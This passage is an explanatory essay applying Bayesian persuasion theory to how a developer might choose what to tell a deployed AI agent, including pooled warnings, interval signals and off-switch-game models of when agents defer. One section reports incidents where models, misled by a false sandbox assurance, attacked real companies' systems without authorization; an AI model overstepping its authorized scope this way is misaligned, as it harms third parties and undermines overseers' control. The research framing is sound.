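# Bayesian persuasion and what a developer should tell a deployed AI agent about its situation

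## How choosing what an agent learns can change what it does

Bayesian persuasion is a theory in economics about how one party can influence another by deciding in advance what the other will learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the theory its name and standard form. The second party knows how and why the first party selected the information, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and then acts in her own interest. Even so, the first party can often get more of what it wants by revealing part of the truth than by revealing all or none of it. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a school that may place its graduates better with coarse grades than with exact ones. It also compares persuasion, which works only through information, with two more familiar ways of changing what people do, which are to alter their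 incentives and to make the desired action easier.

Bayesian persuasion may be useful to the developer of a deployed AI agent. The agent is usually a large language model with access to tools, and it writes and runs code, manages inboxes or places trades over many steps, often with little supervision. The developer usually knows things about the agent's situation that the agent does not, and cannot be sure that the agent's goals always match its own. It therefore has to decide what to tell the agent. It could tell the agent everything, reveal some situations exactly and describe others only in broad terms, say very little, or put honesty first and accept whatever behaviour follows. The theory offers a precise way to compare these policies if the agent responds to information roughly as the theory's rational receiver does, which is a large assumption.

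### The model, step by step

Economists call the two parties the sender and the receiver. The receiver does not know a relevant fact, called the state and written ω. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, the sender is a prosecutor, the receiver is a judge, and the state is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Both start with the same prior, or belief before seeing any evidence, that the chance of guilt is 0.3. The judge must convict or acquit, and she gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

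The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness, but he cannot pay the judge or otherwise change her payoffs. The model represents his choices as a signal, a rule that sets, for each state, the probability of each message the judge might receive. The probability of message s when the state is ω is written π(s | ω).

Events then follow a set order. The prosecutor chooses the signal, and the judge sees which one he chose. Only after that does chance settle the state and then, with the probabilities the signal lays down, the message. The judge reads the message and gives her verdict. What she does with it is mechanical. She works out her posterior, the belief she holds after the message, by Bayes's rule:

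μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where μ₀ is the prior and the sum runs over all the states. Then she picks her best response, the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior. For this judge it means convicting when she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow let ties go the sender's way.)

The prosecutor cannot change the rule after he sees the evidence, and he must report the result truthfully. This is the commitment assumption, which Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves call strong.

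### How the prosecutor gets to 60 percent

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and always acquits. If he orders an investigation that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts all the guilty defendants and only them, so he wins 30 percent of his cases, but he can raise that to 60 percent by choosing a different investigation.

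The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible results, which Kamenica and Gentzkow label i and g. A guilty defendant always produces g, while an innocent one produces i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7. The total probability of g is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of that comes from guilty defendants, so when the judge sees g, her posterior probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and she convicts. Result i has probability 0.4 and occurs only when the defendant is innocent, so it lowers her posterior to 0. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

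No other signal gets the prosecutor more convictions. The judge convicts only if at least half the defendants who produce a given message are guilty, so each innocent defendant in that group must be matched by at least one guilty one. Guilty defendants make up 30% of the total, so at most another 30% can be innocent defendants who are convicted, which limits the conviction rate to 60%.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. Under the prosecutor's signal, she correctly acquits 40 percent of all defendants and correctly convicts 30 percent, so she is still right 70 percent of the time. The signal therefore benefits only the prosecutor, whereas full disclosure would have made the judge right in every case.

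### Why beliefs must average out to the prior

The two posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. The average posterior equals the prior for every signal. If an investigation raised the judge's belief in guilt on average, she could foresee the rise, because she knows how the investigation works, and a rational judge would already hold the higher belief. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a message times the posterior on guilt after it equals π(s | guilty) × 0.3, and since the probabilities π(s | guilty) add up to 1 across messages, the total is 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior Bayes plausible.

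More surprisingly, nothing else restricts the sender. Take any collection of posteriors and any probabilities τ for them, so long as they average to the prior. The rule

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω)

is then a signal that produces exactly those beliefs, and the averaging condition is what makes its probabilities add up to 1 in each state. Put in the courtroom figures and the prosecutor's investigation comes back out: 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for a guilty defendant and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent one. The sender can therefore forget about tests and witnesses for the moment and simply choose a spread of beliefs.

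To find the best spread of beliefs, let V(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and best-responds. For the prosecutor, V is 0 when the belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Suppose a signal produces two possible beliefs, one on each side of the prior. The sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph of V, so the sender wants the line that is highest there. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best attainable payoff is the height, at the prior, of the concave closure of V, which is the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below V. It has the shape of a string stretched over the top of the graph, and it marks the highest payoffs that can be reached by averaging points on the graph. In the courtroom example, the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at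 a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is the prosecutor's best attainable expected payoff.

The construction predates the theory of Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica traces it to the late 1960s, when Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler were working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was concerned that American negotiating tactics might reveal the nature of the country's arsenal.

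### When the sender gains nothing

The sender's gain over silence is the height of the string above the graph of V at the prior. If the prior probability of guilt had been 0.5 or more, the gain would have been zero, because the judge would have convicted anyway and evidence could only have made conviction less likely. If V is concave, the string lies on the graph everywhere, so no signal beats silence whatever the prior. If V is strictly convex, the sender does best by always revealing the state.

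Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that needs no graph. The test is whether there is any belief that the sender, if he privately held it, would rather share than let the receiver act on the prior. If there is none, he cannot benefit from persuasion. If there is one, and the receiver at the prior prefers her default action to every alternative by some definite margin, then some signal strictly benefits him. With finitely many actions, that margin exists at almost every prior. So a sender who dislikes the receiver's default action and knows something that would change her mind can usually benefit from a well-chosen signal, though the benefit may be tiny.

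### From the courtroom to a deployed agent

The developer now takes the prosecutor's place, and the agent takes the judge's. Partway through a task, the agent must decide whether to stop and ask a human before it proceeds. The state is how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, reusing the courtroom numbers for illustration, that 30 percent of tasks are high-stakes. The agent asks whenever it thinks high stakes are at least as likely as low, but the developer would like it to ask every time during its first weeks in service. An agent that always knows the stakes asks on 30 percent of tasks, and one that learns nothing about them never asks. If the developer attaches the same warning to every high-stakes task and to three in seven of the others, and the agent knows this rule, the agent asks on 60 percent of tasks.

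The prosecutor is an extreme case because he wants a conviction regardless of the facts. Most developers would want their agent to ask before acting when the stakes are high and to proceed without asking when they are trivial. The agent may well agree about both cases but differ on how high the stakes must be before it should ask. Such an agent is partly aligned, meaning that its payoff matches the developer's only in some states or only to some degree.

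Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, discuss two interpretations of an AI system's preferences. The first takes them literally as the rewards the system was trained on, though the authors concede that training is complicated enough to leave the resulting preferences opaque. The second uses "AI preferences" as shorthand for choices stable and consistent enough that an observer can describe the system as if it maximised some payoff. The second interpretation is enough for Bayesian persuasion, but it makes the theory's usefulness depend on how coherent the agent's choices are. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make them more coherent.

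The idea of treating an AI system as the receiver dates from at least 2024, when *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* cast the human as sender and the AI as receiver, and recommended persuasion where direct control is impractical. A few months later, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, trained a small language model to choose what information to pass to a larger one before the larger one answered. With GPT-2, an old and weak model, as the advisor, various larger models improved by an average of 16.1 percent on mathematical reasoning and 13.7 percent on code generation. This is evidence that selected information can change what a model produces. But the aim was better answers to maths and coding problems, so we can learn little from it about a receiver whose goals differ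 from the sender's.

### Why the developer cannot simply dictate the action

Persuasion is useful only when the sender cannot dictate what the receiver does. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the receiver's action "noncontractible", meaning that the parties cannot fix it by an enforceable agreement. This condition seems to fit AI agents poorly, because a developer can withhold a tool, block a payment or stop the agent before it deletes a file. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) accordingly distinguishes an agent's capability, what it can do, from its authorization, what the designer permits it to do.

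Permissions do not fully determine what an agent does. In Tian's model, the agent can receive more private information after communicating with the designer, and it then chooses an action that the designer may never observe. Bergemann and colleagues similarly stress that AI agents act and do not only report information, so a designer has to secure obedience as well as honesty. In the ask-first example, a developer can require approval for every bank transfer but cannot list in advance every odd circumstance in which a careful worker would pause. It delegates the task because it wants the agent to exercise that judgement. The agent decides what to do within the permitted range, and what it knows is one of the few things the developer can still adjust. Tian treats the use of information as a separate design tool, alongside rewards and permissions, and finds that full disclosure may not be optimal.

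### Three things a developer may know and an agent may not

An agent may not know the stakes of its task. The developer or its customer knows whether a database is a scratch copy or the live one that customers use, but the two can look identical to the agent. Anthropic writes in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models that its supplementary guidelines often reflect knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. Agents already vary how often they ask for clarification. TechRadar, reporting on Anthropic's data, wrote that Claude pauses to ask more often than humans interrupt it, and asks around twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Complexity is different from stakes, but a message about stakes would also aim to change when an agent stops to ask.

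Another is how closely anyone will review the work. According to the same report, humans oversee around 67 percent of complex coding work, such as writing a compiler, compared with 87 percent of simple tasks. The Decoder, also drawing on Anthropic's research, reported that new users of the company's coding agent automatically approve every action in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. The developer has these averages, but an agent in the middle of a session has them only if someone supplies them.

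The agent may also not know whether its environment is real or a test. It learns about this, as it does about the stakes and the level of review, through a few channels. The developer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. The developer also writes documents, such as guidelines, and trains the model on them or includes them in its context. The developer has little control over tool outputs, which are the results the agent gets when it runs a command or opens a web page.

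Incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show that an agent's prompt and its tool outputs can give it conflicting information about its situation. In most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the environment has no internet connection, "and the model is told as much", according to the company's July report on the incidents. Its fuller September assessment found that in four cases the prompt contained that assurance but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models' tool outputs therefore contained evidence that the targets were real, and the models broke into real companies' systems.

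The models responded differently to the evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran it from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the situation was real, it acknowledged more possible harm but attacked about as often as before. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, though in most re-runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was in scope. It went ahead much less often when it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So a fact about the situation can change what an agent does, sometimes a great deal, but agents do not respond as reliably as the judge in the courtroom example. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, messages always follow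 the rule that the sender announced. The assurance in the prompt was false, so it was not a signal in their sense.

The agent needs to know that rule as well as the message. A warning that appears only on dangerous tasks means something different from the same warning on every task. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments with language models, researchers wrote the rule directly into the receiving model's prompt. In the paper's own version, the persuader explains the rule during the conversation. A seller might tell the buyer that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance that the seller is lying and a 20 percent chance that the seller is being honest. Putting the rule in the prompt looks easier for a developer, who already writes the system prompt and can include the rule beside the message.

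### Interval signals

Unlike guilt, which is a yes-or-no matter, stakes come in degrees, and so does the chance that someone will check the work. When states can be ordered along a line, a particularly simple family of signals is available. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) defines a monotone signal as one that involves no randomness, divides the states into intervals and single points, and reveals which of these contains the true state. A plainer name is interval signal. In *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022), the message is "the state is x" when such a signal reveals the exact state, and "the state belongs to I" when it pools the states in an interval I.

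A developer can divide a scale of possible harm from 0 to 100 into ranges. In some ranges the agent learns the exact level, and in others it learns only which range the level is in. Full disclosure means the agent always learns the exact level, while no disclosure means it learns only that the level is somewhere on the scale. Under what economists call upper censorship, the agent learns the exact level below some cutoff but gets the same message for every level above it. The developer can also tell the agent only whether the level is above or below a cutoff.

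The agent knows where the tape is, so it can still reason about what the tape hides. If all levels are equally likely and a strip covers 60 to 100, an agent that learns the level is under that strip expects a harm of 80. In a much-studied special case, this average, called the posterior mean, is the only feature of the agent's belief that affects either party's payoff.

The unrestricted optimum is often not an interval signal. In *Explainable Information Design*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a school whose students' averages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A better company hires students whose expected average is at least 80, and a lesser company hires those whose expected average is between 40 and 80. The school earns 1 for each placement at the better company, 0.9 for each at the lesser one, and nothing otherwise. Its best policy gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5,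 and a B to the rest. Including the weakest students in the A group lowers that group's average to exactly 80, and leaving them out of the B group raises its average to exactly 40. The school's average payoff per student is 0.925.

No school would publish that policy, and a developer would struggle to defend its counterpart, a single warning that covers both the most dangerous and the most harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues favour interval signals because people can state them, follow them and audit them. They also show that when only the posterior mean matters and the state is continuous, the best interval signal always achieves at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted signal with the same number of messages, and in the worst case only half. The school would lose little, since a plain cutoff at 80 yields 0.92. The prosecutor would lose far more. With two states, his only interval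 signals are full disclosure and no disclosure, so he would be back to convicting 30 percent.

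## The case for telling the agent everything

Full disclosure is one of the interval signals, and it is the best signal of any kind when the agent has exactly the developer's goals. Such an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so extra information cannot make its choices worse on average by the standards it shares with the developer. Suppose that asking a human causes a loss of 1 from delay, that failing to ask on a high-stakes task causes a loss of 10, and that 30 percent of tasks are high-stakes. An agent that cannot tell the tasks apart should ask every time, for a loss of 1 per task, because never asking would lose an average of 3. An agent that knows the stakes asks only when they are high, which cuts the average loss to 0.3.

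The graph of the value function V also shows that full disclosure is best when the agent shares the developer's goals. For any fixed action, the developer's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief. The agent always picks the action whose line is highest at its current belief, so V is the upper edge of these lines. That edge is convex, and full disclosure is best when V is convex.

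Few developers could be sure that an agent's goals match their own exactly, so the argument matters in practice only if it still holds when the goals differ somewhat. In a standard model with squared losses, it holds even when they differ considerably.

### An agent that overreacts or underreacts

Let the state ω be the amount of checking the developer wants the agent to do before it proceeds, which rises with the stakes. The agent does an amount a, and the developer's payoff is −(a − ω)², so large gaps between a and ω reduce the payoff much more than small ones. The agent's ideal amount is ρω + b, and its payoff is −(a − ρω − b)².

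The slope ρ measures how strongly the agent's ideal responds to the state. An agent with ρ = 1 responds as the developer would, one with ρ = 0.5 responds half as strongly, and one with a negative ρ prefers to check less when the developer wants it to check more. The offset b is a preference for more or less checking that stays the same whatever the stakes.

After a message, the agent expects a state of m. The action that minimises an expected squared loss is the average of the target, so the agent's best response is a = ρm + b. Substituting this into the developer's payoff, and averaging over the states that could have produced the message, gives

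V = ρ(2 − ρ)m² + 2b(1 − ρ)m − b² − E[ω²],

where E[ω²] is the average of ω² given the message.

The signal affects the developer's average payoff only through the term ρ(2 − ρ)m². The second term has the same average under every signal because the posterior mean m always averages out to the prior mean. The prior also fixes the average of E[ω²], and b² is a constant. The average of m² is the square of the prior mean plus the variance of m, and this variance grows as the messages become more informative. Full disclosure is therefore best when ρ is between 0 and 2, and no disclosure is best when ρ is negative or above 2. At exactly 0 or 2, every signal gives the developer the same average payoff.

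An agent that knows nothing about the state does the same amount of checking every time, so its error changes by one unit whenever the developer's ideal changes by one unit. A fully informed agent's error changes by ρ − 1 units. Information therefore helps if |ρ − 1| < 1, which gives the limits of 0 and 2 on ρ. The offset b doesn't affect the choice of signal because it shifts the agent's action by the same amount after every message.

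If ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the developer gains ρ(2 − ρ)/12 more from full disclosure than from no disclosure. In the table, b is 0.

| Slope ρ | Developer's loss, full disclosure | Developer's loss, no disclosure | Gain from full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.083 | −0.250 |

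A fully informed agent that is half as sensitive to the stakes as it should be serves the developer exactly as well as a perfectly aligned agent that knows nothing about them. The agent with a slope of 3 overreacts so much that the developer would rather keep it uninformed, even though it would then do the same excessive amount of checking every time. Adding an offset of 0.5 to the agent with a slope of 1 raises the developer's loss by 0.25 whether or not the agent is informed, so the gain from informing it stays at 0.083. The developer would have reason to object to the extra checking, but it would gain nothing by hiding the stakes.

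If the agent learns only whether ω is above or below 0.5, its posterior mean m is 0.25 or 0.75, and the variance of m is 1/16. That is three-quarters of the variance under full disclosure, so even this rough information gives the developer three-quarters of the gain.

### The same result for a lobbyist

In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbyist decides what kind of study to commission to influence a benevolent politician. The politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to equal ω, the socially optimal policy. The lobbyist's ideal is αω + (1 − α)ω*, a mixture of ω and a fixed policy ω* that lies beyond the politician's range. The part of his expected payoff that depends on the study is (2α − 1)m², where m is the politician's expectation of ω after seeing the study. He should therefore commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below.

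The lobbyist's problem becomes the developer's if we treat the sender's ideal action as the state. The politician's ideal action then has slope ρ = 1/α, and the condition α > 1/2 becomes ρ < 2. The fixed policy ω* drops out for the same reason as b. No study can reduce the lobbyist's loss from it, however extreme it is. This depends on the lobbyist's ability to commit, since Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the offset does affect communication in models where the receiver can commit but the sender cannot.

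When there is more than one fact to disclose, the developer may do best to reveal some and hide others. Massicot and Langbort (2022), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, consider a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be k times the truth, which is the same problem with k = 1/ρ. They find the same cutoff, k = 1/2. When the state consists of several numbers, the best signal can reveal some combinations of them and hide others. For example, if an agent makes two unrelated decisions, each depending on its own fact, and has a slope of 1 for the first and 3 for the second, the developer should reveal the first fact and hide the second.

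Massicot and Langbort also relax the assumption that the receiver applies Bayes's rule correctly. The receiver's estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and the sender plans for the worst error in that range. If their goals agree exactly, full disclosure remains best however large the error. If their goals agree only partly, silence beats full disclosure once the possible error is large enough, and a policy that reports the exact state when it is far from its average and stays silent otherwise does better still. So the case for telling a partly aligned agent everything is weaker if the agent is bad at interpreting what it learns.

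### Whether closer alignment calls for more disclosure

The table might suggest that developers should tell agents more as their goals improve. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is not generally true, using a definition of alignment that covers any payoffs. Let v be the sender's payoff and â(μ) the receiver's choice at belief μ, and mark the new versions with a prime. The new preferences are more aligned than the old ones if, for every action a and every belief μ,

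E[v(â(μ), ω)] ≥ E[v(a, ω)] implies E[v′(â′(μ), ω)] ≥ E[v′(a, ω)],

where both sides average over states using μ. In words, whenever the sender liked the receiver's old choice at least as much as some alternative, he likes her new choice at least as much as that alternative too.

Closer alignment can never hurt the sender if his payoff function stays fixed. When the alternative is the receiver's old choice, the definition implies that her new choice is at least as good for him at every belief. V is therefore nowhere lower than before, so the sender's best attainable payoff is no lower either.

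A sender may disclose more or less to a receiver who responds to facts more as he would. Sharing facts with her is more worthwhile, but he also needs less information to persuade her. In the quadratic model with no offset, lowering the slope from 3 to 1.5 moves the developer from silence to full disclosure. In the courtroom example, disclosure falls instead. If the judge convicts when she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.4, instead of 0.5, the prosecutor pools more innocent defendants with the guilty ones and wins 75 percent of his cases. If her threshold falls to 0.3, she convicts everyone without any evidence, and he has no reason to investigate. His payoff rises to 1, but his gain from persuasion falls to zero. Similarly, a developer that wants its agent to ask every time needs to tell a cautious agent less than a bold one.

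For a long time economists could predict the direction of the change only in a few special cases. The latest version of *The comparative statics of persuasion*, from November 2026, gives a general condition for payoffs that depend only on the posterior mean. The condition concerns pairs of posterior means where the sender likes splitting the receiver's expectation between the two at least as much as leaving it at any point in between. If a change in payoffs preserves that preference for every such pair, and keeps it strict wherever it was strict, the sender's best signal does not become strictly less informative. Moving ρ closer to 1 in the quadratic model meets this condition. The signal is guaranteed to become more informative for every prior only if any valley in the graph of the original payoff is also wide, shallow and steep-walled. Many payoffs don't have this shape, and for them the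 effect depends on the prior. The shape requirement is unnecessary when there are only two states.

### Full information and the agent's willingness to wait

Besides a high payoff from the current task, a developer may want the agent to wait for human approval, in case the goals it gave the agent are mistaken. More information can make an agent wait less, even when the agent and the human share the same payoff.

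In the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an AI that shares a human's payoff can act, switch itself off, or wait for her to decide. The human knows everything the AI knows, and the AI is unsure what she wants, so it never does worse by waiting, provided she is rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) keeps the shared payoff but lets each side see things the other cannot.

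The main example in the version that Garber and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 is an assistant that deletes files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only it knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code earns 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code earns 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. Running nothing earns 0.

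If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, and their average payoff is 1. They can get 1.75, the highest average possible, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human then knows that a request for approval means modern code, and she approves it only on version 2.0. Under this policy, an assistant with exactly her goals bypasses her half the time.

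Suppose the human tells the assistant which version she has. The assistant can then run the code whenever the two are compatible, which raises the average payoff to 2, and it no longer needs to ask. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, better information for either side never lowers the payoff from the best joint policy. They also prove that if the human can pass on everything she observes, there is a best joint policy in which the assistant never waits.

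Short of that extreme, extra information can also make an assistant wait more. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that can see roughly how many bugs there are but not whether the programmer is a novice or an expert. Attempting to fix every bug always helps a novice, but helps an expert only when there are many bugs. An assistant that can distinguish only "few" from "more than a few" waits for approval when there are few, and the average payoff is 5/3. If it can also distinguish "some" from "many", it waits when there are few or some, and the payoff rises to 11/6. In other examples, the assistant waits less when the human is given more information, or when she is restricted in what she can tell it.

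The developer therefore cannot assume that telling an agent more, or less, will make it more deferential. Garber and colleagues assume a single round, a rational human and free feedback, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also explain that deference might matter even when the agent maximises the shared payoff, because the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. Full disclosure improves results by the developer's stated measure, but it can remove chances for a person to notice that the measure is wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a related model of when humans should supervise an agent, treats Garber and colleagues' result as directly relevant when the agent is more capable than its overseer.

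Even an aligned agent that knows it is about to cause harm may not ask its operator first. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a shelf bracket about to give way. Going ahead would have an average payoff of −840, compared with 430 if the shelf were sound. The operator cannot see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so she expects a payoff of 49. Unless she reads a question from the robot as a warning, she will tell it to continue. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking. If both understand that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard, an operator who cares about the damage will stop it. Even if there is only a 50 percent chance that she cares, this understanding raises the average payoff by 96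 compared with always going ahead. A developer that tells its agent everything about the stakes must therefore also make sure that the people who answer its questions know what those questions mean.

### When the agent has only a few options

The main objection to the quadratic argument is that its answers are too extreme. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, whereas the lobbyist in their example commissions either a fully revealing study or none. They suggest this may be because real audiences are not fully rational, real lobbyists cannot commit to honest reporting, or real payoffs differ from those in the example. The last possibility matters most here. Partial disclosure can be best when disagreement varies irregularly across states, or when the agent must choose among a few separate actions.

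Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the second case with a firm that decides how much a customer can learn about a product before choosing whether to buy it. The customer would not buy without further information, and the firm wants a sale whether or not the product suits her. Its best policy leaves some customers sure the product is not for them and the others just positive enough to buy, including some who would not buy under full disclosure.

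An agent whose only choice is whether to ask is in a similar position, even if it mostly agrees with the developer. Suppose harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer values a question at the harm minus 0.4, so it wants the agent to ask whenever harm exceeds 0.4, but the agent prefers to ask only above 0.6. This constant disagreement affects the choice of signal here, though it never did in the quadratic model. Under full disclosure, the agent fails to ask when harm is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer's average payoff is 0.16. If the developer reveals only whether harm is above 0.4, the agent expects a harm of 0.7 whenever it learns that it is, so it always asks in those cases. The developer's average payoff is then 0.18, the most that any policy could give it.

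Full disclosure is therefore close to optimal in this case. It falls short by half the square of the gap between the two thresholds, which is 0.02 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.005 for a gap of 0.1. It also requires less knowledge of the agent. If the agent's threshold were really 0.75, the warning would never persuade it to ask, and the developer would get nothing. With full disclosure, the agent would still ask whenever harm exceeded 0.75, giving the developer an average payoff of about 0.12.

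## The case for revealing some states and pooling others

Full disclosure works almost as well for the developer as any alternative when the agent asks for help only slightly less readily than the developer would like. When the difference is larger, the developer can do noticeably better by revealing some states and pooling others. It then sends broad warnings, many of which the agent would ignore if it knew the exact stakes.

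### One warning for every serious task

Suppose the stakes ω of a task are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the agent asks a human before it proceeds, the developer's payoff is ω − 0.5 and the agent's is ω − 0.8. If the agent proceeds without asking, both get 0. The developer therefore wants the agent to ask whenever the stakes exceed 0.5, but the agent asks only if it expects stakes of at least 0.8.

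| Policy | Stakes at which the agent asks | Developer's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | None | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | Above 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Same warning for everything above 0.6 | Above 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Developer dictates the action | Above 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.025 |

Each payoff is the share of tasks on which the agent asks, multiplied by the average payoff from asking on those tasks. An agent that learns nothing expects stakes of 0.5 and never asks. A fully informed agent asks on the top fifth of tasks, where the stakes average 0.9, so the developer gets 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

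The tasks above 0.6 average exactly 0.8. If the developer attaches the same warning to all of them, the agent asks on 40 percent of tasks instead of 20 percent, and the developer gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. That is 50 percent more than under full disclosure, and 96 percent of what the developer would get if it could dictate the agent's choices. It doesn't matter what the agent learns about tasks below 0.6, since it proceeds without asking on all of them.

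The agent bears part of the loss. It would rather have proceeded on the warned tasks between 0.6 and 0.8, and the 0.02 it loses there cancels the 0.02 it gains on the tasks above 0.8. Like the judge in the courtroom, it ends up no better off than if it had learned nothing.

If the agent's threshold is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the developer can get everything it wants, as it could in the earlier example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. A warning about every task above 0.5 gives the developer the full 0.125, compared with 0.105 under full disclosure. The agent gets 0.025, though it would get 0.045 if it knew the exact stakes. The warned tasks average 0.75, so the same warning works for any threshold from 0.5 up to 0.75. For a higher threshold t, the developer has to raise the cutoff to 2t − 1, and its payoff is 2(1 − t)(t − 0.5), against t(1 − t)/2 under full disclosure. At a threshold of 0.9, these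 payoffs are 0.08 and 0.045. As the agent becomes more reluctant to ask, the developer's relative advantage from pooling grows, but its total payoff shrinks, because fewer tasks are serious enough for the agent to think a question is justified, and so fewer of the less serious tasks can be included in the same warning.

### Why the agent acts on a warning it knows to be broad

The developer could write the rule into the system prompt, stating that every task is labeled either "rated above 0.6" or "rated 0.6 or below", with no further detail. The agent can then work out that half of the tasks with the higher label fall short of its threshold, but not which half. It therefore has to ask on all of the tasks with that label or on none of them, and because their average rating is 0.8, it does equally well either way.

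The developer does not have to rely on the agent to break that tie in the developer's favour. If the developer moves the cutoff to 0.61, the agent expects stakes of 0.805 after a warning and strictly prefers to ask. The developer's payoff falls only from 0.12 to 0.119.

The harder part for the developer is keeping to the rule. If a task has stakes of 0.55, a question from the agent would be worth 0.05 to the developer, so it would want to send the warning even though the rule does not allow it. If it did this for every such task, the warning would cover everything above 0.5, and the agent would expect stakes of only 0.75 and stop asking altogether. When the agent's threshold is 0.7, the developer has no such temptation, because it wants to send the warning in exactly the cases the rule covers.

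Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, point to a similar problem for a government that censors the news. If it could decide what to censor after seeing the facts, it would release any fact more favourable than what citizens infer from silence. Citizens would then infer worse and worse news from silence, until they could infer everything. The government in their model avoids this by fixing its policy in advance.

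A developer might get the same protection by limiting what it knows. Kamenica notes that full commitment leads to the same outcomes as a model in which the sender publicly chooses how much he will privately learn, then decides what to disclose in a form the receiver can verify. A developer could rate tasks with an automated classifier that outputs only whether a task is above 0.6. The developer could not then make an exception for a task at 0.55, because it would not know the exact rating. The agent would still need a way to confirm that the label it receives is the classifier's real output.

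### Which expectations a signal can produce

The best single cutoff is 0.6, but the developer could use more complicated signals. It could issue warnings at random, or send the same message for the most and least serious tasks, as the school in the earlier example did with its A grades. To rule out all of these at once, economists work with the posterior mean m instead of the messages. In the ask-first example, m determines what the agent does, and the developer's expected payoff V(m) is 0 when m is below 0.8 and m − 0.5 when m is 0.8 or higher.

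The agent's expectation m must average out to the prior mean of 0.5, but not every distribution of m with that average is possible. Suppose the developer wanted the agent to expect 0.8 on half the tasks and 0.2 on the other half. These average 0.5, and a signal could produce them if the stakes could only be 0 or 1. But when the stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most serious half of tasks averages only 0.75. In general, a message sent on a share q of tasks cannot raise the agent's expectation above 1 − q/2, so no warning can make the agent ask on more than 40 percent of tasks.

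The exact condition is that the distribution of m must be a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. A contraction of this kind results from taking probability that sits at different states and moving it to their common average, as many times as one likes. *The comparative statics of persuasion* gives the formal definition. Write F for the prior's distribution function, so that F(t) is the probability that the state is at most t, and H for the same function for the posterior mean. Then H is a mean-preserving contraction of F if

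∫₀ˣ H(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ F(t) dt for every x between 0 and 1, with equality at x = 1.

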